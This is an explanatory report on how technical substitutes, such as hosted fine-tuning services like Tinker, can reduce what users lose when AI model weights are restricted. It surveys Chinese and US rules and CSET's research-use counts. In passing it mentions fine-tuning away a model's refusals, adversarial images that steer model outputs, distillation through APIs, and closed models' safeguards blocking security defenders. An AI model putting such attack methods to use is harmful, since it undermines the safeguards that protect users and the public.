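# How technical work can lower the cost of restricting access to AI model weights

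## Model weights, and what it means to restrict them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Together with the code that runs the model, they are enough to operate and modify it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the weights on their own machines and charge people to use the model over a network. A weight restriction is any law, licence rule or company policy that limits who may obtain the weights.

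When access to model weights is restricted, users, researchers and rival firms lose things they could have done with their own copy, and engineers can restore some of them. A substitute is a way to support a use that normally needs the weights without handing them over, such as a service that retrains the model to a customer's order. The residual loss is the part of the use's value that even the best available substitute doesn't restore. Work on substitutes lets a society choose a restriction while losing less, and it limits the damage if a government or company imposes one anyway. Neither purpose assumes that restricting weights is wise.

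### What a holder of the weights can do

A large language model is a long chain of layers. In the simplest case, a layer takes a list of numbers x and computes y = f(Wx + b), where f is a fixed function and the entries of W and b are the weights. The weights start out random. During training, a program shows the model a passage of text, uses a loss function L to measure how badly the model predicted the next piece, and shifts every weight w slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, using the update w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. Developers repeat this over trillions of words and count the arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Yet a model with two trillion weights (also called parameters) fills only about two terabytes at one byte per weight, roughly what an ordinary external drive holds.

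Inference means running the finished model to get outputs. A text model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, and the software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Inference does not change the weights. Fine-tuning is further training on new data to change the model's behaviour or skills. It uses the same update rule as the original training but starts from finished weights, so a few hundred or a few thousand examples can be enough. A hospital can fine-tune a model on its own style of clinical notes. An attacker can use the same procedure to weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because that tendency is also stored only in the weights.

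Someone who holds the weights can do both on machines they choose, where the developer can't see what happens. They can also read the model's internal calculations, pass copies on and keep the same version running for years. However, ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that the training data, preprocessing pipelines and training code of most open-weight models stay private, and the licence may still limit what a user may lawfully change or redistribute.

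The alternative is hosted access, in which a customer uses the model over a network while the weights stay on machines run by the developer or an approved host. The customer can type into a website or app, or connect a program through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests from one program to another. The provider receives every request and can log or refuse it. The provider can also replace the model with a newer one or close the customer's account.

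That difference in control is why a public release is final. A provider that hosts its model can switch the service off the same day it discovers a problem. A developer who has published weights can only delete the official download page. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher on Chinese technology policy, notes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that this would have no practical effect, because copies would remain online. The model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. Licence terms still apply after release, but they bind only people whom a court can find. According to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said last October that hackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries.

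### Kinds of restriction

The simplest restriction is a developer's decision not to publish a model's weights. The leading US developers already keep their best models closed. This requires no law, and most users see it as a product decision.

Governments have more ways to restrict weights. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), lists prohibitions on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and limits on APIs and web interfaces. It also describes staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and gathers evidence about risks at each one. Officials cannot examine every model, so export controls and licences usually need a threshold, most often an amount of training computation. A government can instead ban models by name, which leaves other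 models unaffected but requires keeping the list current.

Limiting access to vetted parties is stricter than any of these, because it restricts hosted use as well as the weights. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic said it withheld the model from everyone else because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

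A restriction can even apply to the developer's own staff. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to restrict access by foreign nationals to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* reports that the directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. By 6 July, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade-law bulletin from Shenzhen, listed the withdrawal of the US export control order among its headlines. For a laboratory with an international staff, such an order removes some of the people who would build and repair any substitute.

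### China's draft export rules

Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so a Chinese restriction would affect users worldwide. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. On 16 October the ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48. It proposes 40 additions, 23 of which concern AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence.

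Weights fall on the licence side. Under the draft an exporter would need a licence for the core technology of a large model, meaning its weights, source code, architecture and similar material, if the model meets any one of three tests:

- **Computation.** Training used at least 10^26 FLOP. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have crossed this line by 20 October; the largest stood at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the way there.
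- **Size.** The model has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, among them Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.
- **Rank.** The model stands in the world's top ten in public evaluations. Overall performance counts, and so do narrower measures such as specialised skills, call volume, safety and training efficiency.

Chinese models meet the size test first because Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and favour a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a small part of a very large network for each task. Such a model has many parameters relative to the computation it uses. A laboratory could avoid the size test by designing its next model to have just under two trillion parameters. The rank test is the hardest to plan around, since the draft names no ranking body and a model could qualify on one narrow list.

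Training data is a further ground for control. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a ban on exporting large models provided as services after training on China's "core data", and a licence requirement for those trained on "important data", the less sensitive category. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) combines the data test and the size test, as if a model had to meet both. Akin and ChinaTalk treat them as separate tests, either of which is enough, and on that reading the draft is considerably broader.

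Under the draft, the test for each way of reaching a foreign user is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. This is the useful part of the draft for anyone building substitutes. The ministry explained it in a Q&A reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), and JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), from the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, works through the cases.

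| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Who holds the weights | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| API, website or app, served from China | The provider | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | The user, in reduced form | Outside the controls |
| Provider's own cloud in another country | The provider, abroad | An export; automatic licence possible |
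| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | The customer | An export; licence needed |
| New open-weight release | Anyone | An export; automatic licence |
| Weights already public | Anyone | Outside the controls |

The controls therefore cover a model hosted in a foreign data centre, because someone first has to copy the weights there, but not the same service run from Chinese servers. JT&N also warn that the ministry has not fully defined lightweight on-device deployment in technical terms, so a firm cannot rely on the label alone. Taken literally, the draft is easier on a developer who publishes weights to the whole world than on one who licenses them privately to a single foreign bank. The ministry promises to clear open-source releases on filing, but Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what this would mean in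 practice. He also said that the new compliance requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud companies.

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register before they export. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a social-media account of China's state broadcaster reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. The broadcaster has an interest in showing that the system works, but the report suggests that registration had not stopped releases in the first week.

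The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue had appeared in public reporting by early December. Ding and Anderson still described a draft on 17 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) is dated 3 December and also treats the changes as proposals, but the firm evidently wrote it while comments were open, so it is weak evidence of their status in December.

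In the meantime, Alibaba released its latest Qwen flagship without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models before release. The draft is probably not the only cause of these changes. Alibaba had already kept its top model proprietary in the spring, apparently for business reasons, and the draft also gives laboratories a motive to publish quickly, since the rules won't cover anything published before they are final.

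### American plans for targeted bans

The United States has considered restrictions as a recipient of the same models. By mid-June 2026, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

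In July the New York Times reported that the White House favoured bans on specific Chinese open-weight models over a blanket ban, on national security grounds. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which relays the report, adds that even recent models such as Kimi K3 trailed the leading Western ones by a wide margin on cybersecurity benchmarks, so the security case at that point rested more on expected capabilities than on demonstrated ones. The Times also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models, whose low prices put pressure on both companies, although OpenAI had signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models. Axios, as summarised in ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), reported that officials were weighing regulatory pressure, procurement limits and security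 warnings to discourage American firms from using these models without banning them outright.

The plans became an order in federal procurement. On 24 July, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed a directive, made public in October, that requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and to remove them from their systems, along with third-party tools built on DeepSeek's models. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports the department's concerns that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, collects personal information at sign-up and could pass what federal employees type to Chinese authorities. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* notes that individuals may still download and run the models.

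These reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's hosted service. The order also covers agencies that run the downloaded weights on their own isolated servers, which would send nothing to China. The Chinese draft would leave access through an API served from China unrestricted, but Washington objects to that form of access most, so a substitute that satisfies one government's restriction can be useless under another's.

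No nationwide ban on a named Chinese model had followed by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), dated 15 October, found no Entity List action against the open-weight developers either. Whether that held through November is less certain. On 19 November, the Commerce Department published a rule about advanced chips and remote computing. *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that this rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had given the United States its own export control on model weights, with the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The department had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so the control on weights had never been applied in practice.

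### Restriction and theft

Protecting weights from theft is a separate job from building substitutes for them. A security team tries to stop hackers, spies and dishonest employees from getting a copy without permission. People who build substitutes assume the weights will stay where they are, and try to serve everyone who has to do without them. The law also treats theft separately from what owners choose to share. The State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities in October over alleged theft of AI trade secrets, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026), whereas an export licence governs what an owner may willingly give.

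Securing model weights and offering customers a substitute for them are aims that conflict. A protected copy of a model on a customer's premises can replace handing over the weights, but it puts the file within reach of more people. Hosted access is open to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers and so copies part of its ability without touching the weights. In September, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Anthropic's response in October included a feature that stops users of its models from editing the conversation history. This makes distillation harder, but it also takes a tool away from honest customers who rely on hosted access instead of the weights.

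## Listing what users lose when weights are withheld

The first step in reducing what users lose when weights are withheld is to list the uses that need weights. A useful entry records the use, the people who depend on it, the least access that would meet their needs, and what they would still lose with that access. Engineers need this detail because they can't work out what to build from a general complaint that restriction hurts research.

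Working out the least access a use requires takes the most thought, because people often ask for the weights when they need only one thing the weights provide. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, which runs a large public repository of AI models, its staff asked closed frontier models for help, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese trade report, they turned to GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The defenders needed a capable model that would not refuse them. A hosted model with looser limits for verified security staff would probably have been enough, unless they also had to keep the evidence on their own machines. The list would therefore give a vetted account as the least access for this use, and the residual loss would be the delay for a firm that had not been vetted before the attack.

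### What researchers do with the weights

For research, much of the list already exists. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) recorded what researchers did with open-weight models. They chose eight model families for their popularity and performance, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Meta's Llama-3 (April 2024). For each family they took up to 100 of the most cited papers that mention it in the title or abstract, which gave 557 papers, or 516 without duplicates. They excluded papers that only mentioned or prompted a model, since anyone can prompt a closed model too. That left 258 papers, or 242 without duplicates, in which researchers had done something that required the weights.

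Fine-tuning was by far the most common use, appearing in 174 papers (67%). In 149 of those papers, researchers trained models on new data. For example, a team at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry problems, and one of the resulting models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Other papers tested new training methods. Researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton devised a simpler way to align a model with human preferences, which they could not have run through any commercial API.

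Examination, the study of a model's internals, appears in 27% of the papers. Much of it is interpretability research, but security researchers also need the internals. One team used them to make images that controlled a model's output more than 80% of the time.

Compression also accounts for 27%. It covers deleting some of a model's weights, storing the weights with fewer bits, and training a smaller model on a larger one's internal signals, all so that the model can run on cheaper machines.

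Modification, at 16%, covers other changes to how a model works. For example, researchers in Singapore identified the layers that matter most for safety in Llama-2 and Mistral models and edited them to resist prompts meant to bypass the models' safeguards.

The remaining uses are rarer. Continued pretraining (8%) trains a model further on large amounts of general text, and researchers have used it to improve GPT-2's Spanish. Combination (8%) joins models or parts of models. For example, SkinGPT-4 links an image model to a language model so users can discuss photographs of skin disease. Hardware benchmarking (1%, or three papers) measures how a model runs on particular chips, such as those in a phone.

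Each share is the proportion of papers that fall into a category, and the shares add up to 154% because one paper can fall into several. For example, a paper that compresses Llama-3 and then fine-tunes the compressed version counts under both compression and fine-tuning.

For comparison, Miller and colleagues also reviewed about 200 papers that mention closed models. In 129 of them, researchers used GPT-4 or Claude 3, and all 129 involved prompting. The reviewers had to search separately to find eight papers in which researchers fine-tuned a closed model, all through OpenAI's API.

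### Weak points in the count

The sample ends in 2024, and most of its models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU) or a small cluster. The size threshold in China's draft rules is nearly thirty times 70 billion. Researchers may use models that large differently, if they can run them at all.

The fine-tuning share also depends on which service the papers were compared with. Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models, so Miller and colleagues had to decide, paper by paper, whether a hosted service could have done the same work. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning API as the standard. In June 2025 it accepted at most 512 megabytes of data by default, offered three training methods and three adjustable settings, and returned three measures of progress. During the study OpenAI halved the data limit from one gigabyte and added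 direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Miller and colleagues still counted that method as needing weights, because the API had not offered it when the research was done. Comparing the papers with a more flexible service would give a figure lower than 67%, perhaps much lower.

The sample also over-represents people who publish. Universities were involved in 87% of the papers and companies in 50%. Miller and colleagues draw no conclusions about use outside published research.

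CSET treats prompting as the only use of a model that doesn't require its weights, but researchers who can only prompt still lose something. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models in their current state are generally unsuitable for evaluating or comparing models, as well as for interpretability. For example, CSET describes mathematicians who tested ChatGPT through its website and could not find out which version they were using or set how random its answers were. Providers could easily fix such problems by offering fixed, labelled versions and showing the probabilities behind each answer. Companies that host open models already do much of this.

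### Filling in the list

Miller and colleagues found that the APIs of the time fully supported prompting, partly supported fine-tuning and examination, and did not support the other five uses. Someone building a substitute for the weights also needs to know which of these gaps come from a provider's choices and which come from users not having the weights. As a rough test, a better API could support a use if the work can happen on the provider's machines and only the results need to leave them.

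| Use (share of papers) | Who depends on it | Least access that would serve | Could a better API serve it? | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (67%) | Universities, firms, speakers of smaller languages | Training on the provider's machines, with the user's own data and method | Mostly | Methods the service doesn't support; the data leaves the user |
| Examination (27%) | Interpretability and security researchers, auditors | Reading and changing activations and gradients in any layer | Mostly | The provider sees the experiments and can refuse them |
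| Compression (27%) | People with small machines, efficiency researchers | A compressed copy of the weights | No | Nearly all of it, since the user has nothing to run locally |
| Modification (16%) | Designers of faster or safer models | Running altered model code next to the weights | In part | New designs that the provider's software can't run |
| Continued pretraining (8%) | Language communities, medical researchers | Long training runs that update all the weights | Yes, at a high price | Cost; the provider keeps the trained model |
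| Combination (8%) | Builders of image-and-text systems | Gradients at the model's input, or both sets of weights for a merger | In part | Mergers with models the provider doesn't host |
| Hardware benchmarking (1%) | Chip makers, developers of phone software | The weights on the device under test | No | All of it |

The uses and shares come from CSET. The other columns are largely engineering judgement, and a specialist could fairly dispute the rows marked "in part". The compression row also covers users with different needs. A researcher who only wants to test a compression method could send code to the provider and get back a score, but a user who wants a small model on a laptop needs the weights.

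Because the categories overlap, adding up the "mostly" rows would not show how many papers a better API could have served. Suppose an API handled fine-tuning, examination and continued pretraining perfectly and did nothing else. It could not have fully supported any paper that also involved compression, modification, combination or hardware benchmarking. Those papers make up at least 27% of the total, the share that involved compression, and at most 52%, if no paper involved more than one of the four (27 + 16 + 8 + 1). The API would therefore have fully served between 48% and 73% of the papers. CSET has published its annotations for each paper, so anyone can calculate the exact share for this API or for one they plan to build.

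Miller and colleagues point out that the more access an API grants, the more of the developer's intellectual property it exposes, so developers have a commercial reason to keep their APIs narrow. Developers may therefore not support some of the uses in the "mostly" rows, even though the engineering is possible.

### Uses outside research

Most people who depend on open weights don't publish research. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) covers their interests under three broad headings: confidentiality, competition, and the spread of control beyond a few large developers. Firms in healthcare and finance can use an open model without sending data to its developer. A start-up can build a product without training its own model, and an established firm can't cut off a rival's access to weights the rival already has. Communities too small to interest a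 large company can adapt a model themselves, and a greater variety of models makes it less likely that one model's flaws turn up in every product.

NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to change competition much at the very front of the industry, because training the largest models takes so much computing power. It expected most of the effect to be among firms that build on top of models.

The same four columns work for these uses, although nobody has counted them as CSET counted research.

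| Use | Who depends on it | Least access that would serve | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing confidential data | Hospitals, banks, security teams | A hosted service whose operator can't read the data, or a protected copy on site | Trust in someone else's hardware or software |
| Adapting a model to a language or trade | Smaller language communities, clinics, law firms | A fine-tuning service open to small customers | The provider can refuse the work or end the service |
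| Buying from competing hosts | Anyone sensitive to price | Several licensed hosts | Each host needs the developer's permission |
| Keeping one version for years | Researchers repeating a study, firms with approved systems | A guaranteed fixed version | The guarantee lasts only as long as the company honours it |
| Checking a developer's claims | Regulators, journalists, independent auditors | White-box access for approved outsiders | The developer may choose who gets approved |

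Other sources support individual rows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says people adapt open models for uses including minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) notes that anyone may host an open model and sell access to it, and that this competition usually lowers prices. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommend open models as a stable reference point for comparing new methods.

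A single project can belong in several rows. Researchers in Lausanne built an open medical model with the Red Cross and tuned it to the organisation's humanitarian guidelines. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) quotes Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, describing the result as "theirs to run, change, and keep." A good fine-tuning service would let the Red Cross change a model whose weights were withheld, but the organisation would also need a protected copy to run the model where it chooses and a long-term guarantee to keep it.

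It is hard to say how much each row should count. In a Mozilla survey of about 1,400 developers, 79% used open models, but only 51% of those users got them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla advocates for open models, and Krikorian has called the report partly advocacy. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hobbyists and developers on the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found little empirical research into why people choose open models. For now, anyone filling in this half of the list has to interview users.

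A useful list also leaves out benefits that weights never provided. Independent researchers value open models for letting them check a developer's results. But as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges, nobody can reproduce a model's training from its weights without the training data and code. Restricting weights therefore does not take away the ability to reproduce training, so a substitute for weights does not need to provide it.

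### The right baseline

When a government restricts one model, others usually remain available, so users lose only the difference between the restricted model and the best remaining open model. NTIA applied the same test, counting only the benefits that future open models would add to those of models already public.

Write V(M, A) for the value a user gets from model M with access A. Let R be the restricted model and O the best open model that remains. If the user has no access to R at all, the loss is V(R, weights) − V(O, weights). With a substitute, the residual loss is

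V(R, weights) − max{V(O, weights), V(R, substitute)},

because the user takes whichever is better. Suppose a laboratory would get 100 units of value from the weights of R and 85 from the weights of O. A hosted service worth 70 recovers nothing, since the laboratory does better with the older open model and still loses 15. If engineers improve the service until it is worth 95, the loss falls to 5. A substitute has to beat the open model that users would otherwise fall back on, and a service that is merely better than nothing may find no users.

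Analysts estimate how far O trails the frontier by taking an open model's benchmark score and looking up when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months; its earlier estimate was three. On its capability index the gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, is based instead on the length of task that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, which puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December.

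An average lag of three or four months can be misleading for a particular use. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in the field where defenders most want strong models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of visual and spatial reasoning. In other work the lag hardly matters. GPT-2 supplied 49 of CSET's 258 papers, although it dates from 2019, so researchers evidently found a use for models far behind the frontier. Someone testing a compression method or a phone chip can probably carry on with last year's weights, which makes the losses in the rows that no API can serve much less serious. A regulator auditing the restricted model's safety, however, learns almost nothing from inspecting another model, so V(O, weights) is close to zero and only access to the restricted model itself will help.

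The comparison also depends on what the user could have run. The four-month figure compares models that companies host on large machines. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla scored the best open model that fits on one server 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one GPU 23 points below. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for serving it uses at least 64 AI chips. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that even the much smaller Llama 3.1 405B needed at least $200,000 of GPUs. A clinic with one server could never have run a model of Kimi K3's size, so it loses nothing directly if the next model that large stays closed. It may lose indirectly, because fewer hosts would compete to serve the model and there would be fewer small models derived from it.

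The baseline can also change. If China's draft rules stopped new releases of its strongest models, the published ones would stay online but fall further behind the frontier. After a year without a comparable open release, a four-month gap would grow to about sixteen months. An American ban on using named Chinese models would widen the gap faster, because it would remove models that firms already run. Raschka put Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, so an American firm that had to replace Kimi K3.1 Pro with Ergo would immediately fall nearly three months further behind. Each row of the list should therefore include a fallback model that would remain available under the proposed restriction.

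## Letting users adapt a model they cannot download

Researchers need a model's weights most often for fine-tuning, according to CSET's count. Prompting can't always replace it. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes the software firm C3 AI, whose in-house programming system is absent from public training data. A model that could look up the documentation passed 11% of the firm's coding tests. Frontier models with agents and tools passed about 60% but took around two minutes per response.

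Providers can already offer much of fine-tuning without releasing the weights, through two kinds of service. In the older kind, the customer uploads examples and the provider runs its own training algorithm on them. In the newer kind, the customer writes the algorithm and the provider runs each step on the machines that hold the model.

### Uploading examples to a fixed algorithm

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a typical service of the older kind. The customer prepares a file in which each line pairs a request with a good response. The file needs at least ten lines, and OpenAI sees improvement with 50 to 100. The customer then chooses a base model and can set the number of passes through the file, the number of examples per update and the size of the updates. Minutes or hours later, OpenAI returns the name of a new model, which the customer can use like any other hosted model.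 OpenAI keeps both the original and the new weights.

Some customers can judge an answer more easily than they can write a perfect one. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a version of fine-tuning that suits them. The customer supplies a grader, which is a small program or a second model that scores answers. OpenAI's system generates several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In OpenAI's worked example, a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half of the score depends on whether its verdict (yes, no or needs review) matches the reference exactly. The other half comes from a second model, which rates the explanation from 0 to 1. A correct verdict with an explanation rated 0.5 therefore scores 0.75.

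The grader gives the customer real influence over the model, but the customer cannot change the rest of the training process. This is enough for a hospital that wants clinical notes in its own style, but it is little use to researchers who study training methods, because they have to wait for the provider to add each new method.

### The five operations in Tinker

Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched a service of the newer kind, Tinker, in October 2025. As Thinking Machines' *Tinker* explains, the user writes a training program that runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU, and the program calls the company's servers whenever it needs the model. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, the technical reference, documents the calls. A complete job needs five operations:

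1. The user names a base model, such as Qwen3-8B, and the server attaches a new LoRA adapter to it. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that training can change while the base model stays frozen.
2. With `forward_backward`, the user sends a batch of examples and a loss function. The server runs the model on the examples, works out how a change in each number in the adapter would affect the loss, and adds these gradients to a running total.
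3. With `optim_step`, the server uses the total to update the adapter.
4. With `sample`, the user gets outputs from the model in its current state.
5. With an export call, the user downloads the adapter in a standard format that other software can load.

Gradients accumulate, so a user can call `forward_backward` several times before one `optim_step` to train on a larger batch than fits in a single request.

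### What a LoRA adapter contains

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. An adapter changes the layer formula y = f(Wx + b) to

y = f((W + (α/r)BA)x + b).

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is a small number that the user chooses, and α is a constant that sets the adapter's strength. Training changes only A and B. It usually starts with every entry of B at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the base model.

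For a layer with m = n = 4,096, W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, A and B together have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. But the product BA can change what the layer does in at most 16 independent directions, whereas full fine-tuning could change all 4,096.

Thinking Machines believes that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses, especially reinforcement learning. The company sells a LoRA service, so customers should test this claim on their own tasks. Lorica reports that fairly simple LoRA tuning at the information company Thomson Reuters improved models on the target tasks but made them worse at others. This is one firm's account, and a better-designed adapter might have avoided the problem.

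### Two training methods written with these calls

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce good answers. The usual loss is cross-entropy, L = −Σ wₜ log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability that the model gives to the correct word fragment at position t. The user sets wₜ to 0 for the fragments of the request and 1 for those of the answer, so the model learns only from the answer. Suppose an answer has three fragments, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. They contribute 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11 to the loss, so the second fragment, the one the model found least likely, accounts for most of it. In simplified form the program is:

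```
for batch in batches:
    trainer.forward_backward(batch, "cross_entropy")
    trainer.optim_step(AdamParams(learning_rate=1e-4))
```

Adam is a widely used version of the basic update rule that adapts the step size for each weight.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces the answers and learns from their scores. One step looks like this:

```
sampler = trainer.save_weights_and_get_sampling_client().result()
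answers = [sampler.sample(p, 4, settings).result() for p in prompts]
batch = score(prompts, answers)      # the user's own grading code
trainer.forward_backward_custom(batch, policy_loss)
trainer.optim_step(AdamParams(learning_rate=1e-4))
```

A simple choice for `policy_loss` is L = −(1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄) ℓᵢ, where N is the number of answers, Rᵢ is the score of answer i, R̄ is the average score for that prompt, and ℓᵢ is the log of the probability the model gives to the whole answer. If the four answers to a prompt score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the factors Rᵢ − R̄ are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Lowering the loss makes the two good answers more likely and the two bad ones less likely. If all four score 0, every factor is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. OpenAI warns its customers that a model cannot learn a task by this method if it never succeeds at it.

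The loss function can run on the user's own computer. The server sends back ℓₜ, the log-probability of each fragment, and the user's program calculates the loss and cₜ = ∂L/∂ℓₜ, which measures how much the loss depends on each one. By the chain rule, the gradient for any adapter weight θ is

∂L/∂θ = Σ cₜ ∂ℓₜ/∂θ,

so the server needs only the numbers cₜ to finish the calculation and never has to see the formula for L. The grades stay on the user's machine too, although the text of the examples does not.

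This covers a good deal of the research that the older services could not support. One example is the University of Virginia and Princeton method in CSET's sample for aligning a model with human preferences. Its loss for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l is

L = −log σ(β(ℓ̄_w − ℓ̄_l) − γ),

where ℓ̄ is an answer's average log-probability per fragment, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β and γ are constants. Since the model enters the formula only through log-probabilities, anyone could now write this method as a custom loss in a few lines. It would train an adapter, so the result might differ from training the whole model.

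| What the customer controls | OpenAI's upload service | Tinker | Own copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Fixed, though some customers can supply a grader | Any function of log-probabilities | Anything |
| Order of the steps | Fixed | The customer's own program | The customer's own program |
| Update rule | Fixed apart from a few settings | A choice of two | Anything |
| Weights that training changes | OpenAI's choice | A LoRA adapter | Any of them |
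| What the customer keeps | A model name on OpenAI's servers | The adapter | The whole model |

### Sharing one model among many customers

Adapters also make the service cheaper to run. For customer k, a layer computes Wx + (α/r)BₖAₖx. The first term uses the same W for every customer and accounts for almost all of the arithmetic, so the host can put examples from many customers into one batch, multiply the whole batch by W once, and add each customer's small correction separately.

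Sharing one model and giving each customer a small adapter saves a lot of memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so full copies for a hundred customers would take up 7,000 gigabytes. With adapters 1/128 the size of the model, the same customers would need one shared copy and about 55 gigabytes of adapters, roughly 125 gigabytes in all. The saving is larger during training, because the Adam optimizer stores two more numbers for every weight it trains.

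Sharing also keeps the processors busy. A researcher who rents GPUs pays for them even while grading answers or fixing a bug, but a host can fill that time with other people's work, so small jobs can be cheap. According to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), Thinking Machines had its new model Inkling 2 Small fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B without human help. The job cost $426, took 4 hours 17 minutes and cut the smaller model's prediction error on unseen data by about 15%. The company chose the example and reported the result, so it doesn't show what most jobs cost.

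Network delays count against these savings. If a supervised training step takes half a second and the program waits for two calls to the server, each adding a tenth of a second, the delay lengthens the step by 40%. Tinker avoids most of this by letting the program queue calls in advance, which the server executes in order. A loss that runs on the user's computer still needs an exchange with the server in the middle of every step, plus an extra pass through the model. Users can avoid this exchange by running certain custom losses on the server, but they then have to send the loss and its data there.

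Network delay adds little to the time reinforcement learning takes. OpenAI's guide includes a log from a job in which one step took 731 seconds, with 227 spent sampling answers from the model, 402 on training and 102 on evaluation. Ten network exchanges of a tenth of a second each would add one second to that step, or about 0.1%.

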